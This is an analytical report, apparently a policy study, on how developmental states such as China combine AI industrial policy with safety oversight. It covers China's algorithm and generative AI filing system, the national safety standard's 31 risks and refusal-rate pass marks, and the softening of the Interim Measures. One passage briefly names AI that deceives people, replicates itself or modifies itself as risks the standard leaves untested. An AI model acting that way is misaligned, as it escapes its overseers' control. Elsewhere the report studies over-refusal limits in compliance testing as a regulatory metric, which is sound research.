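# How Developmental States Combine AI Safety Oversight with Industrial Policy

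## What developmental-state theory says and what it implies for safety oversight

A developmental state makes industrial catch-up its main aim and steers firms towards it through a capable bureaucracy. The idea comes from studies of Japan. Scholars soon extended it to South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore and, with more disagreement, to China. Growth in the region was fast enough to need explaining. Wade's *Governing the Market* (1990) reports that Japan grew by just under 7 percent a year over the 25 years from 1960, and South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore by more than 8 percent, compared with 3 percent in the United States and the European Economic Community.

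Several of these governments now want a strong AI industry and also write the rules for AI safety. Those rules may cover anything from a chatbot's answers to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Often one body must both promote and regulate the industry, or the regulator needs the agreement of the body that promotes it. These arrangements raise the question of whether developmental states oversee AI differently from other states, and whether they do it worse.

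The classic books on the developmental state are about growth and have little on safety. Any expectation about oversight is therefore an inference, partly from the theory and partly from how these states handled earlier industries.

### The classic accounts

The concept goes back to the political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982), whose *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* traced the history of Japan's industry ministry. Johnson starts from the observation that all states intervene in their economies, for reasons that include industrial safety, consumer protection, the environment and fostering industries. States differ in how and why they intervene.

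In the countries that industrialised first, the state had little to do with the new factories. When it took on economic work in the late nineteenth century, it did so to keep competition open and protect consumers. In countries that industrialised late, the state led the drive itself. Johnson calls the first approach regulatory, or market-rational, and the second developmental, or plan-rational. In Johnson's account, the United States government has many antitrust rules about the size of firms but does not concern itself with which industries ought to exist, while the Japanese government made that question central to its economic policy. Soviet planning fits neither type, because Soviet planners treated state ownership as a value in itself. Oi's *The Role of the Local State in China's Transitional Economy* similarly places the developmental states of East Asia between the minimal state, which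 only secures contracts and property, and the Leninist state, which replaces the market with allocation by officials.

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran Japan's industrial policy. A Japanese commentator called it the "pilot agency", which has become the general term for a ministry or commission that coordinates such a policy. Johnson's opening chapter, *The Japanese "Miracle"*, describes MITI's powers. Before the liberalisation of the late 1960s and 1970s, no foreign technology entered the country without MITI's approval. Until 1964 the ministry also controlled a foreign exchange budget, and so decided which firms could buy abroad. Yet the government seldom gave direct orders. Firms that followed its signals got tax breaks, easy access to capital and permission to import technology. Firms could ignore them, and a few, such as Sony and Honda, did well without close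 ties to government.

In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that protected firms in South Korea improved because the state gave them support in return for performance. A firm that received cheap credit had to meet targets, above all for exports, and risked losing the credit if it missed them. Many poor countries subsidised industry, but in Amsden's account few made the subsidies conditional in this way. This arrangement gives officials strong leverage over firms but does not require them to use it for safety.

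Wade, a political economist who worked mainly on Taiwan, argued against economists who credited East Asia's growth to free markets or to policies that imitated them. In Wade's "governed market" theory, governments raised investment and changed its composition, and deliberately got some prices "wrong" to do so. Wade also worried about evidence more than most writers on the subject, because a government may only appear to steer the market. A government leads the market when it picks a product or technology and backs it with money or influence, and follows the market when firms propose the project and ask for help. If the firms would have gone ahead anyway, Wade calls the help "small followership".

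The same distinction applies to safety. A rule is small followership if it requires only what firms would have done anyway to protect their reputations. Wade warns that policy instruments may exist only on paper or be too weak to change behaviour. The text of an AI law is therefore weak evidence of strict oversight. A product that a firm delayed, changed or withdrew because a regulator insisted is better evidence.

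The sociologist Peter Evans added the idea of embedded autonomy in a 1995 book of that name. Evans argued that an effective bureaucracy needs regular contact with business to learn what firms can do and where they are stuck, and enough independence to avoid capture, in which business buys its decisions. The choice of contacts also affects safety oversight, because officials who talk every week to manufacturers, and hardly ever to the people living downstream of the factory, will know far more about the cost of a rule than about the harm it would prevent.

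Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist writing in the 1990s, described the contrasting type, the regulatory state. Western European governments were selling state industries, retreating from planning, and building agencies to write and enforce rules for markets. Majone argued that making these agencies independent would make their rules more credible. Politicians facing elections have more reason to bend a rule than an agency outside their control does, so firms and the public can believe that the agency's rules will hold. Such an agency does not choose which industries should grow, whereas in a developmental state the body that regulates a firm may also support its growth.

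Scholars have long disagreed about how much East Asian bureaucrats controlled. Some political scientists hold that Japan's ministries did only what the ruling party let them do. Ginsburg's *Dismantling the "Developmental State"?* reviews the debate and finds that both sides accept three points: the state exercised great power over firms, the public had little part in administrative procedure, and courts interfered less than in America or Europe. The expectations about oversight depend only on these three points.

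### Does China fit?

Scholars disagree about whether China is a developmental state. Chen and Tang (2025), in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, say that it is. They list five defining features: leaders committed to catch-up, a capable and meritocratic bureaucracy, embedded autonomy, coordinated policies for chosen industries, and a pilot organisation. They identify the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, as China's pilot organisation.

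Their own cases fit the theory unevenly. High-speed rail had a powerful pilot agency, the Ministry of Railways, and caught up quickly. The petrol-car industry had no comparable agency. Its leadership passed from a trade association to a state-owned company, then to a department inside the NDRC, then to a department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Local governments often ignored the NDRC department because its rank was too low to compel them. Planners wanted the three largest carmakers to hold 70 percent of the market by 2000, but China had roughly 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014, including Chery, which the city of Wuhu set up in secret.

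Chen and Tang conclude that successful industrial policy requires a powerful pilot agency. Two cases, one success and one failure, are too few to establish that. They also count the electric carmaker BYD among China's world leaders, which is hard to reconcile with their argument unless electric cars had a pilot agency that petrol cars lacked. The comparison does support the narrower and, for this report, more useful claim that China can look like a developmental state in one industry but not in another.

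*China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) suggests that AI in China looked more like cars than trains. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its national AI plan in July 2017, but 14 provinces had already announced 20 AI plans of their own by the end of 2016. Some provinces later relabelled old plans as responses to the national one. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, while the targets of 11 provinces alone added up to 344 billion. In Beijing, the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), fought over who would run AI policy. Zeng concludes that the national plan was a loose slogan that local governments and companies used to pursue their own interests.

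That is a serious objection to the view that China's AI policy is centrally directed. But Zeng wrote before China had most of its AI rules, and the evidence concerns efforts to promote the industry. Provinces can compete fiercely for AI companies while one central office decides which products may launch, so their rivalry over subsidies doesn't show who has the power to block a product.

Local power does not free safety oversight from pressure for growth either. Han and Woodall (2014), in *The Development of China's Developmental State*, class China with Japan and South Korea as developmental states, but acknowledge that the NDRC had to share power with local authorities. In pollution control, this sharing moved the conflict between promoter and regulator to the local level, where the regulator was still losing. Environmental bureaus had to compromise with local leaders, whose careers depended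 on growth. One senior local official told a bureau's director, "If you don't change your mind, we will change your place."

Research by Margaret Pearson and Roselyn Hsueh suggests that China uses many of the institutions of a regulatory state for the purposes of a developmental state, so the choice between the two labels should not matter too much. Pearson studied the regulators that China created for industries such as telecommunications and electricity. Their formal structure made them look independent, but the party's control of appointments and the powers of the planning agency kept them serving the state's industrial aims. In *China's Regulatory State* (2011), Hsueh found that Beijing opened the economy broadly and then reasserted control sector by sector. It kept control of industries it considered strategic, such as telecommunications, and left others, such as textiles, to looser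 and often local control. The creation of an AI regulator in Beijing would therefore be weak evidence of independent oversight, and judging its independence would require seeing whose demands it can refuse.

### Five expectations about oversight

The expectations go by the labels placement, timing, selectivity, instruments and separation. They do not have equal support.

*Placement* concerns which body is responsible for safety. A pilot agency coordinates the policies that affect a chosen industry; Chen and Tang mention tariffs, taxes and finance. Safety rules also affect the industry, since they can delay a product or raise its price. An outside body free to impose such rules could wreck the plan, so leaders who put growth first will not want one. They will give responsibility for safety to a body charged with growth, or require the safety body to get such a body's consent. This follows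 fairly directly from the theory, but it is still an inference. It would be weakened if a safety agency blocked a favoured firm's product over the growth ministries' objections and the decision stood. Consultation between ministries is not evidence either way, because every government consults.

The state should be lenient during catch-up, then tighten abruptly after visible harm. In the passage that comes closest to discussing safety, Johnson argues that a plan-rational state has great difficulty noticing and responding to effects outside its national goal. He compares it to an army, in which "a general is judged by whether he wins or loses". Japan kept up its high-speed growth long after serious environmental damage was common knowledge. During such a period, regulators should be expected to practice forbearance, which means deliberately not using powers they have.

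The theory therefore explains the leniency, and it gives some reason to expect sharp tightening, since the officials who adopt the new priority already have the tools. The claim that visible harm triggers the tightening is a generalisation from history, and the history does not fit it neatly. Han and Woodall find that Japan, South Korea and China all let pollution build up during rapid growth, and that large protests came in Japan in the late 1960s and in South Korea two decades later. In China the authorities received 600,000 protest letters about the environment in 2006, six times the figure for 1997. But China tightened slowly. It had a national environmental agency in 1973, a series of laws by 1993 and a full ministry in 2008, which remained weak within the cabinet. The State Council did not announce its ten broad measures, including a 30 percent cut in pollution from the dirtiest industries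 by 2017, until September 2013.

Evidence against the timing expectation would include a government enforcing binding rules while its industry is still behind and before any accident at home, tightening rules in a long series of small steps, or leaving policy unchanged after a grave public harm. Han and Woodall tie the change in policy to a country's stage of growth, which makes the expectation harder to test. A government that tightens rules because its citizens have grown richer and more demanding can look just like one that tightens them because of a scandal.

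No government can be strict about everything, and *selectivity* is a guess about which harms a developmental state will try hardest to prevent. A product that fails abroad hurts exports, and a scandal at home can ruin a young industry's credibility. Both slow economic catch-up, so under the theory officials have a reason to prevent them. Unrest threatens the political stability that the plan depends on, but the emphasis on public order owes more to the history of particular regimes, especially authoritarian ones, than to the definition of a developmental state. Harm that is spread thinly across many people, or that appears years later, threatens none of these interests. Han and Woodall describe the result for the environment as "an implicit license to pollute". They also report that the Chinese government began a study of "green GDP", which subtracts environmental costs from output, and scrapped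 it on finding that pollution had cancelled out more than 3 percent of GDP for 2004.

Sustained, costly enforcement against a slow, scattered harm that nobody is protesting about would be evidence against selectivity. So would a state's indifference to a defect that was driving away overseas customers. "Public order" is such a broad term that almost any strict rule can look like a defence of it to an analyst who already knows the rule is strict. Analysts therefore have to classify the harm before they look at the enforcement.

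Developmental-state theory implies that leaders should neglect the risk of losing control over AI, because the harm has not happened and may be years away. But if leaders came to see an uncontrolled AI system as a threat to their own rule, the theory would imply that they should take the risk seriously. Evidence of how they thought about the risk therefore matters as much as evidence of what they did about it.

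For *instruments*, developmental states are expected to prefer filings, standards and pilots to bans and lawsuits, and this expectation has the best support in the texts. In a passage reproduced in Yang's *Japanese Political Economy and Industrial Policy*, Johnson praises administrative guidance, the practice of steering firms through official advice under broad legal powers. Johnson argues that detailed laws never cover every contingency, yet their detail still limits what administrators can do. In Johnson's view, legislatures and courts should serve as "safety valves" that restrain the bureaucracy when it goes too far and otherwise protect it from interest groups. Ginsburg likewise puts administrative discretion at the core of the model.

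The specific tools for AI are an extrapolation from that preference. In a filing, or bei'an, a company submits an algorithm or AI service to the CAC, which checks it and issues a number. This gives officials information and a moment of leverage without committing them to a detailed rule. They can revise a technical standard faster than a statute. A pilot lets them try a policy in one place first, and Zeng cites the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's point that such experiments shift the risk onto local governments, which make convenient scapegoats if things go wrong. By contrast, a ban gives up the market, and a lawsuit leaves the decision to a judge.

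Discretionary oversight can be strict. A Japanese firm that could not get MITI's approval did not get the foreign technology. Developmental states try to preserve this discretion, and a filing system in which officials can quietly refuse to issue a filing number may constrain companies more than a statute with large fines that nobody collects. Evidence against this account would be a statutory ban, which officials could not waive, on a product the state is promoting, or damages suits by injured users that change what companies build.

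Politics can also weaken the preference. Japan passed its first administrative procedure law in 1993 and South Korea in 1996, and both laws in principle limited what officials could do informally. Ginsburg finds that Japan's law barely constrained the bureaucracy, because the long-ruling party had little reason to open up policymaking. Democratisation had given Korean politicians stronger reasons to do so. One should therefore expect the instruments pattern to be weakest in South Korea, stronger in Japan and strongest in China.

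*Separation*, the expectation that governments split the promoter from the regulator after a disaster, is based only on history. If anything, the theory implies the opposite, because a pilot agency's strength comes from coordination and governments should be reluctant to break it up. A disaster can overcome that reluctance because it discredits the promoter as a judge of its own industry, and the public can immediately see a reorganisation. Nuclear power in Japan and railways in China suggest the pattern. Because the expectation was drawn from these cases, they can show at most how regular the pattern was, and AI provides a newer test of it.

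A split with no disaster before it would be evidence against the idea that disasters lead governments to separate safety oversight from industrial promotion, and so would a disaster that left the promoter in charge of safety. It is harder to judge whether a split is real. When China broke up its railway ministry in 2013, according to Chen and Tang, the new railway administration took on both oversight of the industry and the implementation of industrial policy. This was still a joint mandate, under a new name. Who appoints a new regulator's head, who funds it and who can overrule it are better evidence of its independence than the date it was founded.

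### The argument that such a state can be good at safety

Growth-minded governments may still regulate well, because they have able officials, detailed knowledge of the firms, and control over licences and credit that the firms badly want. If their support depends on a firm's performance, they can make safety one of the requirements.

Developmental states may also have a commercial motive for strict safety oversight, because a latecomer has to persuade strangers to buy its goods. In the 1970s Taiwan's government worked through semi-official organisations to raise technical standards and quality control among small exporters, which helped them overcome barriers in foreign markets. An AI company that wants hospitals or foreign governments as customers also needs their trust, and may welcome a demanding regulator that vouches for it. Johnson's comparison of Japan with the United States in the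 1970s gives this argument some historical support. Johnson writes that once a plan-rational state shifts its priorities to a problem such as pollution, it will commonly deal with it more effectively than a market-rational state.

Johnson also gives the best reply, on the same page. The plan-rational system handles routine problems well, while the market-rational system is strong on critical ones, because rules, procedures and clear executive responsibility help people to act when "problems of an unfamiliar or unknown magnitude arise". Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns such problems. The commercial motive is also limited, because buyers notice a machine that breaks but not a flaw that will appear in five years. A regulator whose purpose is to keep buyers happy has no special reason to look for such a flaw.

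Early rules that are seriously enforced, with no accident having prompted them, would be evidence against the timing expectation but would fit the capacity argument well. This is the one observable point on which the two conflict. Anyone who holds both can explain either strict or lenient oversight, and therefore can't predict which will occur.

### Four rival explanations

A government could match all five expectations for reasons that have little to do with developmental ambitions.

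A state may oversee AI to protect the regime. A ruling party that fears what people will read or organise will police AI for political content first, and its oversight will be strictest where political risk is greatest, even where this costs the industry money.

The rules may also result from bargaining between ministries, without a common strategy. Zeng describes four central agencies each fighting for control of AI policy, and this competition fits the bargaining explanation at least as well as it fits the idea of a pilot agency.

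Governments also copy foreign laws. If a rule's wording and timing follow those of a foreign law, such as one from the European Union, the condition of the domestic industry may explain very little about the rule.

Any state may be lenient with its own companies when it believes it is in a technology race. If the United States, which has no pilot agency, is lenient for that reason, then leniency in China, Japan or South Korea is poor evidence that they are acting as developmental states.

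## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings

China oversees AI products mainly through a filing called bei'an. A company usually needs a filing number before it can launch a public chatbot, and officials decide whether to issue one, so the system is a good test of the instruments expectation. China also publishes the safety standard that companies test against, and counting the harms it lists provides evidence about selectivity.

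### Three sets of rules, three procedures

The registry began with recommendation algorithms, under provisions in force since 1 March 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises these as covering algorithms that create content, personalise recommendations, rank or filter information, or dispatch service workers. A provider has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning that it could shape what many people think or help them organise. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise points out that the deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so the drafters probably intended filing as a way to keep records rather than to grant permission to launch.

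Provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since 10 January 2023, extended the filing duty to synthetic text, images, audio and video. They also required watermarks and banned content that harms the "nation's image", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Companies that supply the technology to other businesses also had to file, so Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and again for the version it sells to corporate clients. Until April 2023, according to the Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 85 percent of new entries were recommendation or search algorithms. The number of generative algorithms then grew more than tenfold.

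Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 provisions. The text added little to the existing rules, but the CAC built a second, far more demanding procedure alongside the existing one. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," a Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise.

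There are now three procedures:

- *Algorithm filing* covers recommendation, search and ranking as well as deep synthesis. Bit Wise's sources described it as largely a formality.
- *Generative AI service filing* covers models that a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide by a firm that sells services to app developers. Officials test the product before launch.
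- *Registration*, or dengji, covers applications that only call a filed model, usually through a programming interface (API). Local offices handle it, as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, confirms.

Some products need both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, give the example of a product that combines a text generator, which needs a generative AI filing, with search and ranking algorithms, which need algorithm filings. A product with no generative feature needs only the algorithm filing. Bit Wise describes a wider overlap, in which even a public chatbot with no search engine normally goes through algorithm filing and then generative AI filing, because deep synthesis includes most generative AI.

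### One company's route to a number

Suppose that Lakeside, an invented start-up in Hangzhou, fine-tunes an open model into a chatbot and wants to put it in app stores. Launching it publicly would trigger the duty to file. Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape* that the system excludes internal tools, unreleased research and overseas services, so Lakeside could train and study the chatbot indefinitely without telling the CAC. However, industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes apply the filing requirement to products intended only for business customers.

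Lakeside starts with the algorithm filing. In an online form, it lists each dataset it used and the source, and declares whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal data. It also uploads a security self-assessment. The completed forms are secret, but Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked out what they contain from screenshots in the registry's user manual and concluded that companies do not have to hand over their code.

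The generative AI filing requires more documentation than the algorithm registry. Lakeside submits another safety self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Under the 2024 version of the safety standard, a company that assesses itself must get signatures from its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of legal affairs.

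Lakeside also gives the Zhejiang office of the CAC test accounts so that officials can try the chatbot before launch. Bit Wise's sources agreed that content matters most in these tests but disagreed about who runs them. Some said provincial offices test the models themselves, others said those offices forward the papers to Beijing, and some lawyers believed that the CAC used outside agencies. If the testers dislike the answers, Lakeside retrains the chatbot and tries again.

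When the central CAC is satisfied, it completes the filing and issues a number. Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months. Most of the numbers for generative AI services in Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combine a place, a product name and a date, so Lakeside's would probably begin with "ZheJiang". Lakeside must display the model's name and number in the app or on its product page. If Lakeside had called another company's filed model through an API, it could have registered with the Zhejiang office instead of making a generative AI filing.

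The public learns little from these filings. The public record of Lakeside's chatbot would give the number, date, company, province and perhaps a very brief description. The entries for older algorithms are longer but hardly more useful. Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list, for example, describes a method an outsider could have guessed: the algorithm adds up searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

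The CAC has the self-assessments, data sources, keywords and test questions, and it has used the product itself. Its officials may not be able to make use of all this information. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting where ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the regulator.

### The 31 risks and the pass marks

Lakeside's test questions have to follow a standard. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards, released the first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The new standard is only "recommended", so companies have no legal duty to follow it, but its introduction describes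 it as support for filing and registration. Bit Wise, in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, expected the draft to become binding in practice.

Both versions list the same 31 risks. A company needs at least 2,000 questions to test whether its model produces content involving these risks, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords to detect it. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Each category has its own minimums.

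| Category | Risks | Test questions | Keywords | Questions to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 | 180 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none | none |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | none | none |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | none | none |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 | 2,500 | 340 |

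The socialist values category is broader than its name suggests. Three of its eight risks are narrowly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The rest are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. The commercial category includes copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and the category on other people's rights includes defamation, privacy and harm to health.

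To pass, at least 90 percent of the model's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen test questions must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of 300 questions drawn from a bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of 300 drawn from a bank of questions it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. A general chatbot can't avoid politics either, because the questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

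Say Lakeside's chatbot gives 93 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Its score is 90.7 percent, which is enough. But it refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should refuse (94 percent), and it needs to refuse 285. Lakeside retrains it to be more cautious. The chatbot now refuses 291 of those questions (97 percent), but it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7 percent), and the limit is 15. Lakeside has to retrain it again, this time to be less cautious.

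A score pooled over 31 risks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. If Lakeside's bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum 20 about trade secrets, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. The chatbot could leak a secret in response to all of them and lose only about one percentage point. The refusal test provides a second check for only the 17 risks in the first two categories, not the other 14.

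Companies must also reject a training data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 96 percent of 4,000 training items checked by hand must be free of such content.

Neither version requires a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. The general provisions of the 2024 document asked companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for any of these. Bit Wise noted that the draft national standard dropped the passage, and the final list of risks does not restore it. An examiner could stretch "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another" to cover a recipe for nerve gas, but the standard doesn't require questions about such things. China deals with loss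 of control in other documents.

The national standard is more detailed than its predecessor and in places less strict. It adds checks for backdoors in models and rules for models that run on phones. But it moves the 95 and 5 percent refusal thresholds into an appendix "for reference", and makes it optional for labelling rules to cover all 31 risks. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Peter Evans called this kind of contact between officials and business "embedded autonomy", though it also let companies help write the standard that applies to them.

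NetEase, which sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices often ask for more than the standard requires. It advises companies to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. NetEase has an interest in making compliance sound difficult, but its account is plausible because officials who run their own tests can set their own pass mark.

### What the records show

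Filings are growing quickly. By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 generative AI services and registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 30 June 2026, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). By 31 October, they had reached 1,245 and 955. In September and October, companies registered 224 applications and filed 133 services, so a growing share of new products seems to run on models that another company has filed.

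These figures understate how many models China has. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), published in July, reports 1,509 models, but companies had filed only 439 services by the end of June, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Part of the gap is presumably models that nobody offered to the public.

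Researchers use the records to map the industry. In April 2025, Trivium, a research firm, combined the public deep-synthesis and generative AI entries and counted 3,739 tools, of which 3,234 were deep-synthesis algorithms. It looked up the owners in state databases, used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by sector, and checked a sample of 500. State-affiliated bodies held about 22 percent of the entries and foreign companies 0.5 percent. Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three, so the number of entries is a poor guide to technical strength.

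Qian's analysis for ChinaTalk covers more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and builds partly on Trivium's data. Qian left out recommendation algorithms and compared those developing models with those deploying existing ones. Private companies dominated both groups, and five provinces accounted for over 80 percent of the activity. Qian concludes that China's AI industry is closer to a free-for-all than to a centrally directed race. This agrees with Zeng's account of provinces pursuing their own plans. However, the evidence is much better for consumer products than for anything else, because the registry doesn't cover military research or companies' internal systems.

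The records also list model families rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single "DeepSeek" entry. This is inconvenient for researchers and a more serious problem for safety.

### Permission to launch

Scholars disagree about whether the generative AI filing is a licence in practice. Angela Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices, but Matt Sheehan described officials who withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots. Like a licensing authority, officials try the product before launch and can keep it offline.

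The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is unknown how often the process keeps a model offline. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed a filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have applied. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. Without a formal refusal, a company has little to challenge in court, and researchers cannot count rejections.

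After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, companies rushed to deploy it and to build rivals, and the resulting entries reached the registry roughly three and six months later. Qian attributes part of this lag to the review. The CAC has been under pressure to shorten the review. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling with the volume of filings and might reserve the full procedure for high-risk models. That August, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs.

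The delay occurs mostly at a product's first filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new filings for September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing entry, although companies update their models constantly. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after an "important" update. Bit Wise found that the draft gave little guidance on what counts as important, and the final text does not define the term either. Officials stay in touch with companies after launch, so they may examine some updates informally. Still, the permission seems to depend more on the product's identity than on its abilities, so a much more capable successor could reach the public under the existing filing number.

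China relies on app stores for much of the work of catching services that launch without permission. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), quotes the operator's explanation that the apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China, including one from MIIT. The Interim Measures had not yet taken effect, so the missing permits did not include a generative AI filing.

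The checks have since become more systematic. Apple now has a page where developers of chatbots, image generators and similar apps for mainland China submit their filing information, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The deadline for existing apps is 31 January 2027, and developers of new apps must supply the information when they apply. Yin and colleagues also warn that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content.

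### Rewards for filing

Local governments treat filings as an industrial achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026) advertises the city's more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total.

Qian found dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offering one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. Between 2023 and 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million yuan (about $715,000). MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, so a reward of that size can affect where a company sets up and whether it files. The rewards may explain some of the growth in filings.

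Districts and cities pay rewards for filings, which gives them a reason to want filings approved. This conflict of interest is limited because a provincial office takes the application and the central CAC completes the filing. If NetEase is right, provincial offices are also stricter than they need to be. The risk is greater for registration, which local offices handle without the central CAC.

The central government could use the same records to plan the industry, because the records show who is building what, and where. But Qian's evidence is about local governments pursuing a numerical target, and it does not show the NDRC or MIIT using the registry to choose which companies to support.

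### Testing instruments and selectivity

The filing system fits the instruments expectation closely. The legal duties are broad, a recommended standard supplies the detail, and the CAC turned a formality into a demanding test without first changing the law. MITI once had similar leverage over Japanese firms that needed its approval to import technology. China does have harsher tools. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the AI generated. But the filing system has nothing like the unwaivable bans or user lawsuits that would count against the expectation.

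The filing system's fit with industrial policy is weaker evidence of motive. Bit Wise compares the CAC's continuing contact with AI companies to its supervision of online platforms, which aims to control content. A government with a strong interest in censorship but no industrial ambitions would have found the filing just as convenient.

The selectivity expectation is less accurate. It correctly predicts that the tests put public order first and leave out dangerous capabilities, but not that they cover nine discrimination risks and require as many questions on each as on subversion. Discrimination is a harm spread across many people, which is the kind a developmental state would be expected to neglect. Insults to a region or an ethnic group can cause unrest, but classifying discrimination as a public-order risk for that reason stretches the term after the fact.

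The standard's treatment of reliability is a bigger problem for the theory. A state that worried mainly about the commercial success of its AI industry would want to know whether the products work. Reliability accounts for two of the standard's 31 risks and 40 of its 1,130 required questions, and it applies mainly to sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The standard also has a general provision on improving accuracy, but it sets no pass mark. These priorities fit a government protecting itself from what chatbots might say better than one trying to win customers abroad.

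## China's Interim Measures for generative AI

The generative AI filing comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which officials softened considerably during drafting. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final text, dated 10 July, turned several absolute duties into duties to make an effort and added promises of help for the industry. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but seven government bodies issued the final rules.

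### What changed between April and July

Cai Peng (2023), of the law firm Zhong Lun, set the two Chinese texts side by side in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft, 11 April 2023 | Final text, 10 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the service (Art. 4) |
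| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| After a violation | Retrain within three months so that the model does not repeat it (Art. 15) | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
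| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers (Art. 20) | No fine of its own (Art. 21) |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt unless offered to the public in mainland China (Art. 2) |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public (Art. 6) | Only for services that could shape opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Promotion | One article (Art. 3) | Three articles (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

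The most important change concerns accuracy. Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, and no developer knows how to prevent this entirely. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper calls the April draft's standard "effectively impossible". A single wrong date was arguably a breach under that draft, whereas the July wording requires officials to judge whether the company made a serious effort.

If the chatbot made by Lakeside, the invented start-up, falsely told a user that a local teacher had a criminal record, the draft would have required Lakeside to filter the answer and, within three months, train the model not to produce it again. That could be expensive, and nobody could promise that it would work. The CAC dropped the deadline in the final text, but Lakeside would still have to stop the answer and correct the model. It would also have to report the incident to the authorities, which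 the draft did not require.

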